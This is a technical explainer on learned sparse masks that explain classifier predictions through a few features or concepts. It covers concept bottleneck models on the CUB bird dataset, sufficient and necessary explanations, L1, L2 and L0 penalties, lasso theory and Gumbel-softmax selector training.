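# Learned sparse masks for explaining a classifier's predictions by a few features or concepts

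## What a selection mask is and what it is meant to show

A selection mask is a vector that marks which inputs a classifier may use for a prediction. It has one entry per input, where an entry near 1 keeps the input and an entry near 0 hides it. The inputs can be pixels, words, table columns, or human-readable descriptions. Researchers train masks to keep as few inputs as possible while preserving the prediction, and they offer the remaining inputs as an explanation of it.

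A classifier that identifies the species of a bird in a photograph might first score the photograph on 312 descriptions, such as "wing color black" or "bill color red". For each species, it then computes a weighted sum of the scores, and it predicts the species with the highest sum. A mask selects which scores count toward the sums. For one photograph, it might keep five scores, so that the other 307 add nothing to any species' sum. Someone who wants to know why the classifier predicted "northern cardinal" then has only five scores to examine.

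The 312 descriptions come from CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that is the standard benchmark for this kind of classifier. Five is a round number, at the low end of how many descriptions masks keep in practice. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) trained a dozen versions of such a model on CUB, and the masks kept between about 6 and 56 descriptions per photograph. In a user study, they showed people the kept descriptions and how much each contributed to the answer. One bird's list included +1.22 for a red bill, +1.09 for a specialized bill shape and −0.04 for a grey breast.

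A *feature* is one input to a classifier, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table. A *concept* is a human-readable property computed from the input, such as "red beak", which a classifier can use instead of raw features. The *selector* is the model that produces the mask, and the *predictor* is the model that classifies from the masked input. In the bird example, the selector is a single matrix that turns a numerical summary of the photograph into 312 mask entries, and the predictor is the set of weighted sums.

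### The objective

Most learned masks come from minimizing some version of one cost, averaged over the training examples:

L( f(x̃), y ) + λ · Ω(m), where m = s(x) and x̃ = m · x + (1 − m) · r

Here x is the example, s the selector and m the mask. The multiplication is entry by entry, so x̃ equals x where the mask is 1 and r where the mask is 0. The vector r holds the *replacement values*, which the predictor receives in place of hidden features. The predictor is f, and y is the answer it should give. The loss L grows as the predictor's answer moves away from y. Ω(m) measures the size of the mask, and λ is a weight the researcher chooses.

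If Ω counts the kept concepts, λ is in effect the penalty for keeping each one. For example, if λ is 0.05, a mask with six concepts and a loss of 0.30 has a total of 0.60. If dropping the weakest concept raises the loss to 0.33, the total falls to 0.58 and the concept is dropped. If the loss would rise to 0.36, the total would be 0.61 and the concept stays. When λ is zero, there is no penalty for keeping every concept, and when λ is very large, the empty mask has the lowest total. The length of the list therefore depends on λ as well as on the photograph, so a list of five concepts is not evidence that the classifier needs exactly five.

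Each part of the formula has variants. Ω can count the non-zero entries (an L0 penalty), add up their sizes (L1) or add up their squares (L2), and these choices produce quite different masks. For text, *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) adds a penalty for every switch between selected and unselected words, which favors whole phrases over scattered words. The loss in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) has one term for predicting the right label on the full input, another for agreement between the predictions on the masked and full inputs, and an L1 term that keeps the mask small.

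The choice of replacement value can decide the result. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, hid parts of photographs behind a constant color, random noise or a blur. In one test they looked for the smallest deletion that would stop a network from recognizing a pole. With a constant color, the fitted mask left the pole in place and added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky, which stopped the recognition just as effectively. This happened less with blur. In the bird classifier, the replacement value is zero, so a hidden concept adds nothing to the sum.

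### How a concept bottleneck model works

The bird classifier is a *concept bottleneck model*, a classifier that first predicts concepts and then computes the label from them alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks. A network g turns the photograph x into concept scores, and a second model f turns the scores into a label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Training requires photographs annotated with both species and concepts.

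Koh's group compared three ways to train the two parts on CUB, using 112 of the concepts. In the independent version, f learns from the annotators' concepts and receives g's scores only when the model is in use. This version misclassified 24.0% of test photographs. In the sequential version, f learns from g's scores, and the error rate was 24.3%. The joint version trains both parts at once on a weighted sum of concept error and species error. Its error rate was 19.9%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network with no concept training. The design is attractive because a user can correct a wrong score, such as one that mistakes a shadow for a black wing, and see the predicted species change.

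All of this assumes that the score named "black wing" responds to black wings, and it may not. The 2020 setup assigned concepts to species by majority vote, so if most crow photographs show black wings, every crow photograph gets the label, even one where the wings are out of frame. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that these labels matched the annotations of individual photographs for only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. The best classifier trained on the per-photograph annotations alone, without the images, named the right species 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of concept bottleneck models is commonly above 70%.

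Some of that gap may come from the labels, because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph and a yes-or-no label misses shades of color that a network can pick up. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as a rough reference point, not a ceiling. But when they restricted the network to small patches of the image, the accuracy of predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, so much of the information in the scores was about the bird as a whole. A mask selects among these scores, so the concept names it lists are only as accurate as the match between each name and what its score measures.

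That link can be very weak. Many recent models use no concept annotations and take their scores from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which rates how well a photograph matches a piece of text. Panousis and Marcos found that, on CUB, these ratings were close to chance at detecting the named attributes. Their most accurate masked model used these ratings and still identified 83.2% of the birds, but of the concepts its masks kept, annotators had marked only 15% as present.

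### Masks for a task, a class or a single example

The oldest masks cover a whole task. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, is a linear regression with an L1 penalty on its weights. The penalty drives some weights to exactly zero, which removes those features for every example. Work on concepts still uses task-wide selection. For example, *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a procedure that builds a set of concepts by adding, in each round, the one that best reproduces a teacher model's output.

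A mask can also apply to a whole class. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), an elastic net, which combines an L1 and an L2 penalty, leaves each class with 25 to 35 non-zero weights. Every photograph of a cardinal then has the same list of candidate concepts. Each list is short, but the lists differ between classes, and the classifier has to compare all the classes to make a prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) reports that sparse class weights hardly reduced the total number of concepts in use, so it adds a gate that switches concepts off for each input separately.

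Such a gate produces a *per-example mask*, which is computed separately for each input. It can keep "red crest" for a bird that faces the camera and "tail shape" for one that faces away. The number of concepts it keeps can also vary. *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) reports that, with the stronger of two image encoders, the masks kept 13.4% of 211 concepts on average, or about 28, but the mask for one CUB photograph in the paper kept about 53.

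Researchers developed per-example selection between 2016 and 2019, first for words and pixels. Lei and colleagues built the mask into the classifier. Their selector picked words from beer reviews, and their predictor estimated the reviewer's rating from those words alone. They trained the two together without annotations of which words mattered. For ratings of a beer's appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96% of the selected words were in sentences that human annotators had marked as about appearance.

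Fong and Vedaldi instead fitted a mask to an existing classifier. They froze the network and adjusted the mask for one photograph over 300 steps, and had to start again for each new photograph. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) avoids this repetition by training one selector on many examples of an existing classifier's behavior. The selector then produces a mask for any input in a single pass, but the user must choose the number of features in advance. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets that number vary from one example to the next.

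A mask can be learned after the classifier is trained or during training, and the choice affects what the mask explains. A mask fitted afterwards explains the classifier that people use, but that classifier has usually not been trained on partly hidden inputs and may behave strangely on them. Bassan and colleagues give this as a reason for training the classifier and mask together, and they report comparable accuracy. The resulting mask explains the new classifier, but it provides little information about one trained earlier without a mask.

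### Sufficient, minimal, smallest and necessary

Suppose the mask for a cardinal keeps only the concept "red crest". Even a perfect mask would show only that the crest is enough for the classifier's answer. The classifier may still have used other concepts, and its answer might have been the same without the crest.

A set of features or concepts is *sufficient* if the prediction stays the same when all the others are replaced. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives the strict version, in which S is sufficient for an example x if f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible z. Here the features in S keep their values from x, and the others take theirs from z. Looser versions require the prediction to stay the same for only one replacement value, or only with high probability. A sufficient set is *minimal* if nothing can be dropped from it, and *smallest* if no other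 sufficient set has fewer members. A feature or concept is *necessary* if it belongs to every sufficient set.

Suppose the classifier answers "cardinal" when the bird has a red crest, or when it has both a red beak and a black face. The photograph shows all three features.

- Five of the eight possible sets are sufficient: the four that contain the crest, and the pair of beak and face.
- Two of those are minimal. The crest alone is one. Beak and face together are the other, because dropping either of them leaves the answer open.
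- Only the crest alone is smallest.
- No concept is necessary, since the two minimal sets have no member in common.

The mask that keeps only the crest is sufficient, minimal and as small as possible, yet the classifier would still have predicted "cardinal" without the crest. It also used the beak and the face, which together were enough for the same prediction. The mask leaves them out because the crest was already enough, and including them would have increased the size penalty.

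If the classifier instead requires a red crest and either a red beak or a black face, there are two minimal sets, crest with beak and crest with face, and both are smallest. The crest is now necessary, though not sufficient by itself. A mask that keeps the crest and beak does not show that the crest is indispensable while the face can replace the beak.

Under the strict definition, a concept is necessary, meaning that every sufficient set includes it, exactly when changing it alone can alter the prediction, so one can check necessity without listing the sufficient sets. If some sufficient set leaves the concept out, that set already fixes the prediction, and changing the concept alone cannot alter it. If every sufficient set includes the concept, then all the other concepts together are not sufficient, so some change to this one alone must alter the prediction. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations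 in Propositional Abduction* (2025) makes a related distinction for logical explanations of observed facts, using "necessary" for what belongs to all minimal explanations and "relevant" for what belongs to at least one. In the first cardinal rule, all three concepts are relevant and none is necessary.

Finding a smallest set is also harder than finding a minimal one. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) points out that an example can have several minimal sets of different sizes, and the search for the smallest has to cover all of them. A trained selector is not guaranteed to have done this.

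### Explaining the model and explaining the data

A mask that keeps "red crest" can also be read either as a claim about the model, that the classifier computes its answer from the red-crest score, or as a claim about the data, that a red crest predicts the species among real birds. When features are correlated, one claim can be true while the other is false.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of computing Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among all the features instead of selecting a few. They trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but they deliberately left out body mass index. The first method breaks the links between features and gives body mass index no credit, because the model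 doesn't use it. The second tracks how the expected prediction changes once a person's body mass index is known. It does give body mass index credit, since heavier people tend to have larger waists.

Both calculations are correct, but they suit different users. A rejected loan applicant wants to know which features affect the prediction of this bank's model. In a simulation with real loan data, Chen, Janizek and colleagues reset applicants' features to the average, starting with those ranked most important. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the model-based ranking than with the data-based one. A biologist wants to find the genes that govern a drug response, whichever model is used. When the same researchers simulated a response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, the data-based ranking recovered more of the 40 than the model-based one.

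The target y in a mask's objective can be the true label or the classifier's own output. With the true label, the mask selects whatever predicts the label, which is how Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) frame the task in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Using the classifier's output does not guarantee that the mask shows what the classifier uses. In the 2018 method of Chen, Song and colleagues, the selected features go to a second network, which learns to predict the classifier's output from them. In the mortality example, such a network could predict quite well from body mass index as a stand-in for waist circumference, and the mask could keep a feature that the classifier never received. To learn what the classifier itself uses, one has to send the masked input back through it, as Fong and Vedaldi did, and accept the problems with replacement values. When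 nobody has access to the classifier, the mask can only be read as an explanation of the data. This is the setting of *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which estimates feature importance from data and recorded predictions.

On either reading, a mask does not show what causes the outcome. Koh and colleagues stress that correcting a concept score changes the model's version of the concept but not the world. They give the hypothetical example of a swollen, arthritic knee. A classifier may rely on its swelling score, and swelling may well predict the severity of arthritis across patients. A mask that keeps "swelling" would then be right on both readings, even though reducing the swelling would not improve the arthritis.

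## What L1, L2 and counting penalties do to a mask

L1, L2 and counting (L0) penalties all discourage large masks. They differ in whether mask entries reach zero and in what happens when two concepts carry the same information.

### A single entry

Suppose every mask entry is fixed except one, m, such as the entry for "red crest", and the loss is (a/2)(m − m*)². Here m* is the value that would give the best predictions without a penalty, and a sets how fast the loss grows as m moves away from m*. Most smooth losses have roughly this shape near their lowest point.

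With an L1 penalty the total cost is (a/2)(m − m*)² + λm, since m is never negative. The slope of this cost is a(m − m*) + λ, which is zero at m = m* − λ/a. If that value is negative, the cost rises all the way from m = 0, so the best entry is zero. In one formula:

m = max(0, m* − λ/a)

With an L2 penalty μm², the slope is a(m − m*) + 2μm, and it is zero at

m = a·m* / (a + 2μ)

This is smaller than m*, but it is positive whenever m* is. The L1 penalty has slope λ however small the entry is, whereas the slope of the L2 penalty, 2μm, approaches zero as m does, so removing the last bit of an entry barely reduces the L2 penalty. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, give the same kind of formulas for the weights of a linear regression with uncorrelated features.

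An L0 penalty adds λ for each non-zero entry, whatever its size. Shrinking an entry without zeroing it doesn't reduce the penalty, so its best non-zero value is m*. Setting it to zero removes the penalty of λ but raises the loss by a·m*²/2. The entry therefore stays at m* if a·m*²/2 is larger than λ, and otherwise becomes zero.

The table shows the results for a = 1, λ = 0.2 and μ = 0.2. The elastic net uses both penalties, which gives max(0, a·m* − λ) / (a + 2μ).

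| Best value without a penalty | L1 | L2 | Elastic net | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

L2 alone never removes a concept. L1 removes the weakest one but also takes 0.2 off each of the others.

### Why counting is the aim, and why it is hard

Researchers want a mask to give them a short list of concepts, and the L0 penalty is closest to that goal. Examining five concepts takes the same work whether their mask entries are 0.9 or 0.3.

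Gradient-based training can't minimize a count directly, because it moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and slight moves don't change a count except at zero, where it jumps. Trying every mask is also impossible, because 312 concepts allow 2³¹² masks, about 10⁹⁴. Jia and Rinard (2023) point out in *Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask* that the exact problem is NP-hard, since one can write a standard hard logic puzzle as the loss of a mask. No known method solves every such problem efficiently.

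One way around this is to work with probabilities. Let zⱼ be 1 if the mask keeps concept j and 0 if it hides it, and let πⱼ be the probability that it is 1. The expected value of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1, so the expected count is

E[z₁ + … + zₙ] = π₁ + … + πₙ

If a mask keeps three concepts with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the expected count is their sum, 2.0. Unlike the count itself, this sum changes smoothly, so gradient-based training can lower it. The prediction loss still depends on sampled masks, which need separate methods. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, penalized the expected count to remove parts of neural networks during training. Their gates can be exactly zero, and a closed formula gives the probability that each gate is nonzero.

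Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, applied a similar penalty to per-example masks. They tested their method on five synthetic datasets with known informative features and scored the selections with F1, which is 1 when a method finds all the right features and no others. Their method scored between 0.86 and 1, and the lasso scored between 0.13 and 0.63. Part of that gap reflects the task, because the datasets were nonlinear, while the lasso is linear and picks one set of features for all samples.

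Penalties of this kind are still in use. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) adds the gates of Louizos and colleagues to networks that model how materials behave, so that people have fewer active parameters to interpret.

The expected count has the form of an L1 penalty on probabilities instead of mask values. The two differ in the loss, because with a mask value of 0.5 the predictor always receives half of the concept's score, whereas with a probability of 0.5 it receives the whole score half of the time and nothing otherwise.

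If every mask entry must be exactly 0 or 1, the L0, L1 and squared L2 penalties are equal, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. Jia and Rinard train such masks with the squared L2 penalty. Its slope is positive at 1 and zero at 0, so it acts only on concepts the mask currently keeps.

### Two interchangeable concepts

Large concept lists often contain near-duplicates, such as "red beak" and "bright red bill". Suppose two concepts carry identical information and have mask values m₁ and m₂, and the loss is (1 − m₁ − m₂)². The loss is then zero whenever the two values sum to 1, regardless of how that total is split between them.

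With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.2, the loss depends only on the sum s = m₁ + m₂. It equals (1 − s)² + 0.2s, which is lowest at s = 0.9. The masks (0.9, 0), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.45, 0.45) all have a loss of 0.19, so the result depends on where training started and how it proceeded.

An L2 penalty does favor an equal split, because two entries with a given sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal. With μ = 0.2, each entry m satisfies −2(1 − 2m) + 0.4m = 0, which gives m = 1/2.2, or about 0.45.

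The elastic net, which uses both penalties, also gives equal entries. The condition becomes −2(1 − 2m) + 0.2 + 0.4m = 0, so m = 1.8/4.4, or about 0.41. The two entries add up to 0.82 and the loss is only 0.03, so the soft mask predicts well.

To turn these numbers into a list of concepts, researchers often keep only the entries that reach a cut-off, such as 0.5. Here the cut-off removes both concepts, although the prediction needs one of them, and the loss rises from 0.03 to 1, the same as for an empty mask. L2 alone fails in the same way. L1 fails only if training happens to end with both entries between 0.4 and 0.5.

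Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 would keep both concepts, one more than necessary, and would drop every copy in larger groups. With these penalties, n identical concepts receive 1.8/(2n + 0.4) each, which is 0.28 for three copies and 0.17 for five, so no single cut-off suits groups of every size.

It is safer to remove the smallest entry, refit the rest and repeat. Once one of the two concepts is gone, the other's entry rises to 1.8/2.4 = 0.75, which is above the cut-off. Running the predictor on the final list, with each entry set to exactly 0 or 1, would also expose the error.

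If the mask is instead sampled, so that each concept is either fully on or fully off, the loss is 0 when exactly one concept is on and 1 when both or neither are. At probabilities of 0.45 each, both are on 20% of the time and neither is 30% of the time, so the expected loss is about 0.51. The penalty on the expected count raises the total to 0.69. At probabilities of 1 and 0, the loss is 0 and the total is 0.2. The best solution therefore keeps either one of the concepts and drops the other.

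This holds beyond the example whenever the concepts are sampled independently. The expected cost is then linear in each probability with the others held fixed, so moving that probability to the better of 0 and 1 never raises the cost. Some mask made only of 0s and 1s is therefore at least as good as any mixture. Yang and colleagues report that most of their gate values ended at 0 or 1, and Jia and Rinard report the same of their masks, so a cut-off of 0.5 does little harm in those cases.

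### The scaling loophole

So far the predictor has been fixed. When it trains together with the mask, L1 and L2 penalties on the mask alone have a loophole.

Suppose a concept has score c, mask entry m and weight w, so it adds w·m·c to the sum for a species. With m = 0.5 and w = 0.8, it adds 0.4c. Dividing m by 100 and multiplying w by 100 gives m = 0.005 and w = 80, which still adds 0.4c. The prediction is the same, but the L1 penalty on m is 100 times smaller and the L2 penalty is 10,000 times smaller.

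The same change can apply to all 312 concepts at once. The whole penalty can then approach zero without any entry reaching zero, so the mask excludes no concepts. This can also happen in a neural network if its first layer multiplies the masked inputs by weights. Shrinking the entries this way doesn't lower a counting penalty, since 0.005 counts as one entry just as 0.5 does. The problem also doesn't arise when the mask is fitted to a frozen classifier, as in the method of Fong and Vedaldi, because the weights can't grow to compensate.

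Another way to close the loophole is to penalize the weights as well. Training often does this already through an L2 penalty called weight decay. The prediction depends only on the product β = m·w. Since (|m| − |w|)² ≥ 0, we have m² + w² ≥ 2|m·w| = 2|β|, with equality when m and w have the same size. For a given β, the smallest possible value of the L2 penalty (λ/2)(m² + w²) is therefore λ|β|, which is an L1 penalty on the product.

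In the example, the squares of m = 0.5 and w = 0.8 add up to 0.89. Setting both to about 0.63 keeps the product at 0.4 and lowers the sum to 0.80, which is twice the product. For the rescaled pair, 0.005 and 80, the sum is about 6,400.

Hoff (2016) proved this equivalence for the lasso in *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization*, showing that any local minimum of the two-factor problem gives a local minimum of the L1 problem. Two penalties can therefore produce exact zeros in a product even though neither produces a zero when applied to a single number.

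In *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025), Kolb, Frost and colleagues extended the result to more factors. Splitting a weight β into a product of D factors, each with an L2 penalty, acts like a penalty on |β|^(2/D). Two factors give L1, and three give |β|^(2/3), which shrinks large values less and is closer to a counting penalty. A common recipe, with L1 on the mask m and L2 on the weight w, also gives the power 2/3, because minimizing λm + μw² over all pairs with product β leaves a penalty proportional to |β|^(2/3).

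The equivalence changes when the mask differs between examples but the weight w does not. If mᵢ is the mask entry for example i and βᵢ = mᵢ·w, the smallest value of the average of mᵢ² plus w², for given βᵢ, is 2√(average of βᵢ²). This is a group lasso penalty. It can remove a concept from all examples together, but it doesn't tend to remove it from one photograph and keep it in another. L2 penalties on both the mask and the weights can therefore shorten the task's list of concepts without making the list for each photograph short.

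The factored form also trains better than a plain L1 penalty. The gradient of an L1 penalty stays the same size as a weight approaches zero, so plain gradient steps overshoot and oscillate around zero. *Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb et al., 2025) shows this in a small example where the factored version moves smoothly to zero. In the same paper, networks trained with factored weights were sparser than networks trained with plain L1 at similar accuracy, even after small weights were pruned from both. A mask that cuts negative values off at zero also avoids the oscillation.

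The gradient of each factor is multiplied by the other factor, so both gradients are zero when both factors are zero. Hoff notes that this point can be stationary without being a minimum. A concept that reaches zero too early may therefore stay out of the mask even if it would be useful later.

### What lasso theory adds

When the predictor is linear and the whole task shares one mask, L2 penalties on the mask and the weights amount to a lasso on their products, so results about the lasso apply directly. These results are only a guide for a neural selector, because its training problem can have many separate local minima.

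*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ryan Tibshirani, 2012) shows that, for a given dataset and λ, the lasso has either one solution or infinitely many. If there are many, they all make the same predictions on the data and have the same sum of absolute weights, and no two give a feature opposite signs. If the features come from a continuous distribution, the solution is unique with probability one, however many features there are. The result also covers logistic regression, a common linear classifier.

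Ties therefore arise mainly with discrete features, such as yes-or-no concept labels. In the CUB setup that assigns concepts to each species by majority vote, any two concepts that occur in exactly the same species have identical columns.

Tibshirani built an example with five observations and ten features, where the fourth feature is the average of the second and third. One algorithm's solution used features 1 to 4, and another's used only features 1 to 3. Across all solutions, the third feature's weight ranges from 0 to 0.62 and the fourth's from 0 to 1.25, so a solution can omit either one, but none omits both. The second feature's weight is always at least 0.25, so every solution includes it.

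But the second feature can be computed exactly from the third and fourth. Replacing it with them would leave the predictions unchanged but increase the sum of the weights. So a feature can appear in every lasso solution just because the alternatives have a larger penalty. This is weaker than necessity as defined earlier, which requires the prediction itself to depend on the feature.

Even a unique L1 solution can be unstable. Suppose the second of the two interchangeable concepts is 1% weaker, so that the loss is (1 − m₁ − 0.99m₂)². The L1 solution is now unique, with 0.9 for the first concept and 0 for the second. If a new sample of photographs made the first concept 1% weaker instead, the solution would be 0 for the first and 0.9 for the second.

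In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) assumed that only some features determine the outcome and found that whether the lasso recovers exactly those, given enough data, depends on the "irrepresentable condition". To check it, we use linear regression to predict each irrelevant feature from the relevant ones, then add up the coefficients, flipping the sign of any whose feature has a negative effect on the outcome. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant feature.

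In their example, the outcome is 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise. A third feature, x₃, has no effect of its own but equals (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ plus noise. The coefficients add up to 4/3, so the condition fails. With 1,000 observations, the lasso selected x₃ first and never dropped it, whatever the value of λ. The penalty favors x₃ because one unit of weight on it replaces 2/3 of a unit on each of the other two, reducing the total weight from 4/3 to 1. For a bird, "black upperparts" could displace "black wings" and "black back" in the same way. When Zhao and Yu changed the outcome to −2x₁ + 3x₂, the signed coefficients canceled out, and the lasso recovered the right pair.

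They also checked how often the condition holds for randomly generated correlations. With 32 features, it held in 83% of cases when 4 were relevant and in 1.3% when 16 were. With 256 features, which is closer to the size of the bird list, it held in about 20% of cases when 32 were relevant and in none when 64 were. Real concept scores do not follow these random correlations, so the percentages don't apply to them. But the decline as the number of relevant features grows is still a reason not to treat a long lasso selection as the set of true causes.

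Zhao and Yu attribute the failure to shrinkage. In the table above, L1 shrinks an entry from 0.9 to 0.7. This leaves part of the entry's effect unexplained, and an irrelevant but correlated feature can be selected to make up for it. One remedy they tested uses the lasso only to shortlist features, then searches subsets of the shortlist. It recovered the right features in their simulations.

Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net for a different problem. Their main example was genetics, where a dataset may contain thousands of genes but fewer than 100 samples. Genes in the same biological pathway are often highly correlated, and a biologist wants to see the whole group. The lasso tends to pick one gene from the group more or less arbitrarily, and it can't select more genes than there are samples.

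The L2 part corrects both faults. Zou and Hastie proved that the elastic net gives identical features identical weights, and similar features similar weights. If two features have correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, the difference between their weights, divided by the sum of the absolute outcomes, is at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, where λ₂ is the weight of the L2 penalty. For ρ = 0.995 and λ₂ = 1, the limit is 0.1. In the example with the 1% weaker concept, the elastic net gives 0.42 and 0.41, where L1 gave 0.9 and 0. The elastic net's solution is also always unique.

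This *grouping effect* suits the biologist, who keeps every gene with a non-zero weight. It suits a minimal explanation less well because the group contains more concepts than the prediction needs, and a cut-off can remove the whole group. Zou and Hastie noticed that the two penalties together shrink the weights twice, and they multiply the result by 1 + λ₂ to undo part of the shrinkage. For the two interchangeable concepts, this correction raises each entry from 0.41 to 0.49, which is still below 0.5.

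### Penalty weight or fixed budget

Under L0, λ is the amount added to the loss for each concept kept, as in the earlier example. Under L1, a concept stays if the loss would fall by more than λ per unit as its mask entry rises from zero. With either penalty, the researcher doesn't know until after training how many concepts the mask will keep.

Louizos and colleagues note that two classical statistical criteria, AIC and BIC, are L0 penalties with λ set in advance. The penalty per parameter is 1 unit of log-likelihood in AIC and half the logarithm of the number of observations in BIC, or about 3.5 for 1,000 observations. Both criteria apply to a model fitted to a whole dataset, so they give little guidance on how long the list for one photograph should be.

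The list can also change length abruptly. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues put gates on the internal channels of an image-recognition network in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) and tried a wide range of penalty weights. More than 80% of the gates stayed active as the weight increased across several orders of magnitude, but the share fell below 40% when the weight was slightly higher still.

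Under an L0 penalty, some list lengths are not optimal for any λ. Suppose two concepts identify a species only in combination, and the loss is 1.0 with neither, 0.9 with the better one and 0.2 with both. Adding the penalty gives totals of 1.0, 0.9 + λ and 0.2 + 2λ. The one-concept list has a lower total than the empty list only if λ is below 0.1, and a lower total than the two-concept list only if λ is above 0.7. No λ meets both conditions, so the optimal list goes from two concepts to none as λ rises past 0.4.

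A budget limits the number of concepts directly. We minimize the loss using at most k of them. In the example, k = 1 returns the better single concept. Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained networks with a limit on the expected share of active gates. Their procedure raises λ while the network is over the limit and resets it to zero once the network is within it. The networks reliably reached the chosen share, with competitive accuracy. To get exactly k features, Jia and Rinard search over λ, starting from 0.001, until the mask keeps that number.

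For per-example masks, the choice also determines how list lengths vary. With a fixed budget of five concepts per photograph, a bird photograph that needs only one concept can still get five, while one that needs eight loses three. A penalty with a single λ lets the lengths differ, because a concept must lower the loss by at least the same amount in every photograph to be included. A limit on the average count caps the total across photographs but lets hard ones use more of it.

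*AnyBottle* needs neither λ nor a fixed k to make a prediction. It puts its concepts in one order for all photographs, and during training it repeatedly cuts the list at a random point so that the classifier learns to work with any number of concepts from the top. For a new photograph, it adds concepts in that order until the classifier's confidence passes a threshold, leaving out any that are barely active. Harder photographs therefore get longer lists. If recognizing a bird depends on the twelfth concept, the method still has to go through the first eleven. It also stops early when the classifier is confident but wrong, so a short list does not mean that the prediction is right.

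## How a network learns to choose inputs for each example

Fong and Vedaldi's method fits a new mask to each photograph, while a trained selector needs only one pass per photograph. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) calls the use of a selector *amortized* explanation, because the work of training the selector is spread over all later examples.

Using a selector can save a lot of computation. LIME, a popular explanation method without a selector, alters an example many times and fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs. Chen and colleagues point out that this takes thousands of runs of the classifier for every example.

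A selector trained on patients with known diagnoses can also compute a mask for a new patient from the features alone. If the objective uses the true label, fitting a separate mask for that patient would require the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict. Separate masks can also overfit when they are trained together with the predictor. Yang and colleagues warn that, with few examples, the model could pick one feature per example and memorize the training set.

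A selector's disadvantage is that it uses the same weights for every example. It may give an unusual bird a mask that suits more common birds, and no further steps correct that mask. A mask fitted separately to one photograph can be adjusted until it works for that photograph.

### Why a hard choice has no useful gradient

Gradient-based training, which works in small steps, fails on a hard choice between keeping and hiding an input for the same reason that it fails on a count.

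Suppose the selector gives "red crest" a score of 0.62, and the mask keeps every concept that scores above 0.5. Changing the score to 0.61 or 0.63 doesn't change the mask, so the loss doesn't change either. The gradient is zero, whether or not keeping the crest was a good choice. The mask changes only when the score crosses 0.5, and the gradient is undefined at that jump.

Choosing masks at random solves part of the problem. Suppose the selector outputs a probability π of keeping the crest, and the total loss, including the penalty, is 0.3 with the crest and 0.5 without it. The expected loss is 0.3π + 0.5(1 − π), which changes smoothly and falls by 0.2 per unit of π. Training can use this slope to adjust the selector's weights. But calculating the slope exactly requires the loss for both masks, and with 312 concepts there are far too many masks to try, so training has to estimate it from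 one or a few sampled masks.

Jia and Rinard use a simple method called the *straight-through estimator* to learn masks that cover a whole task. Each mask entry has an underlying number and is 1 if that number is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The prediction uses this rounded mask, while the gradient calculation ignores the rounding. Louizos and colleagues object that the estimator is biased, meaning that even its average over many samples can differ from the true gradient. Jia and Rinard nevertheless got competitive results with it. They keep the mask fixed for the first tenth of training, when the network's other weights are still changing rapidly.

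### Gumbel-softmax sampling with a fixed number of features

L2X, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Explain*, replaces the hard choice with a nearly hard one that has a gradient. It aims to maximize the mutual information between the selected features and the classifier's answer, which is how much the features' values reduce uncertainty about the answer. Computing this would require the distribution of the answer given any subset of features, so L2X trains a predictor to estimate that distribution. The average log-probability that the predictor gives to the classifier's answer is, apart from a constant, a lower bound on the mutual information. Raising this bound is the same as lowering an ordinary prediction loss.

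To pick one feature, L2X starts with the selector's probabilities p₁, …, p_d, which add up to 1. For each feature it draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and computes

Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

The noise Gᵢ follows a Gumbel distribution, so feature i has the largest value of log pᵢ + Gᵢ with probability exactly pᵢ. Picking the feature with the largest value would therefore sample features with the right probabilities. The second line, a softmax, replaces that pick with weights that add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how close the weights are to a single 1 with zeros elsewhere.

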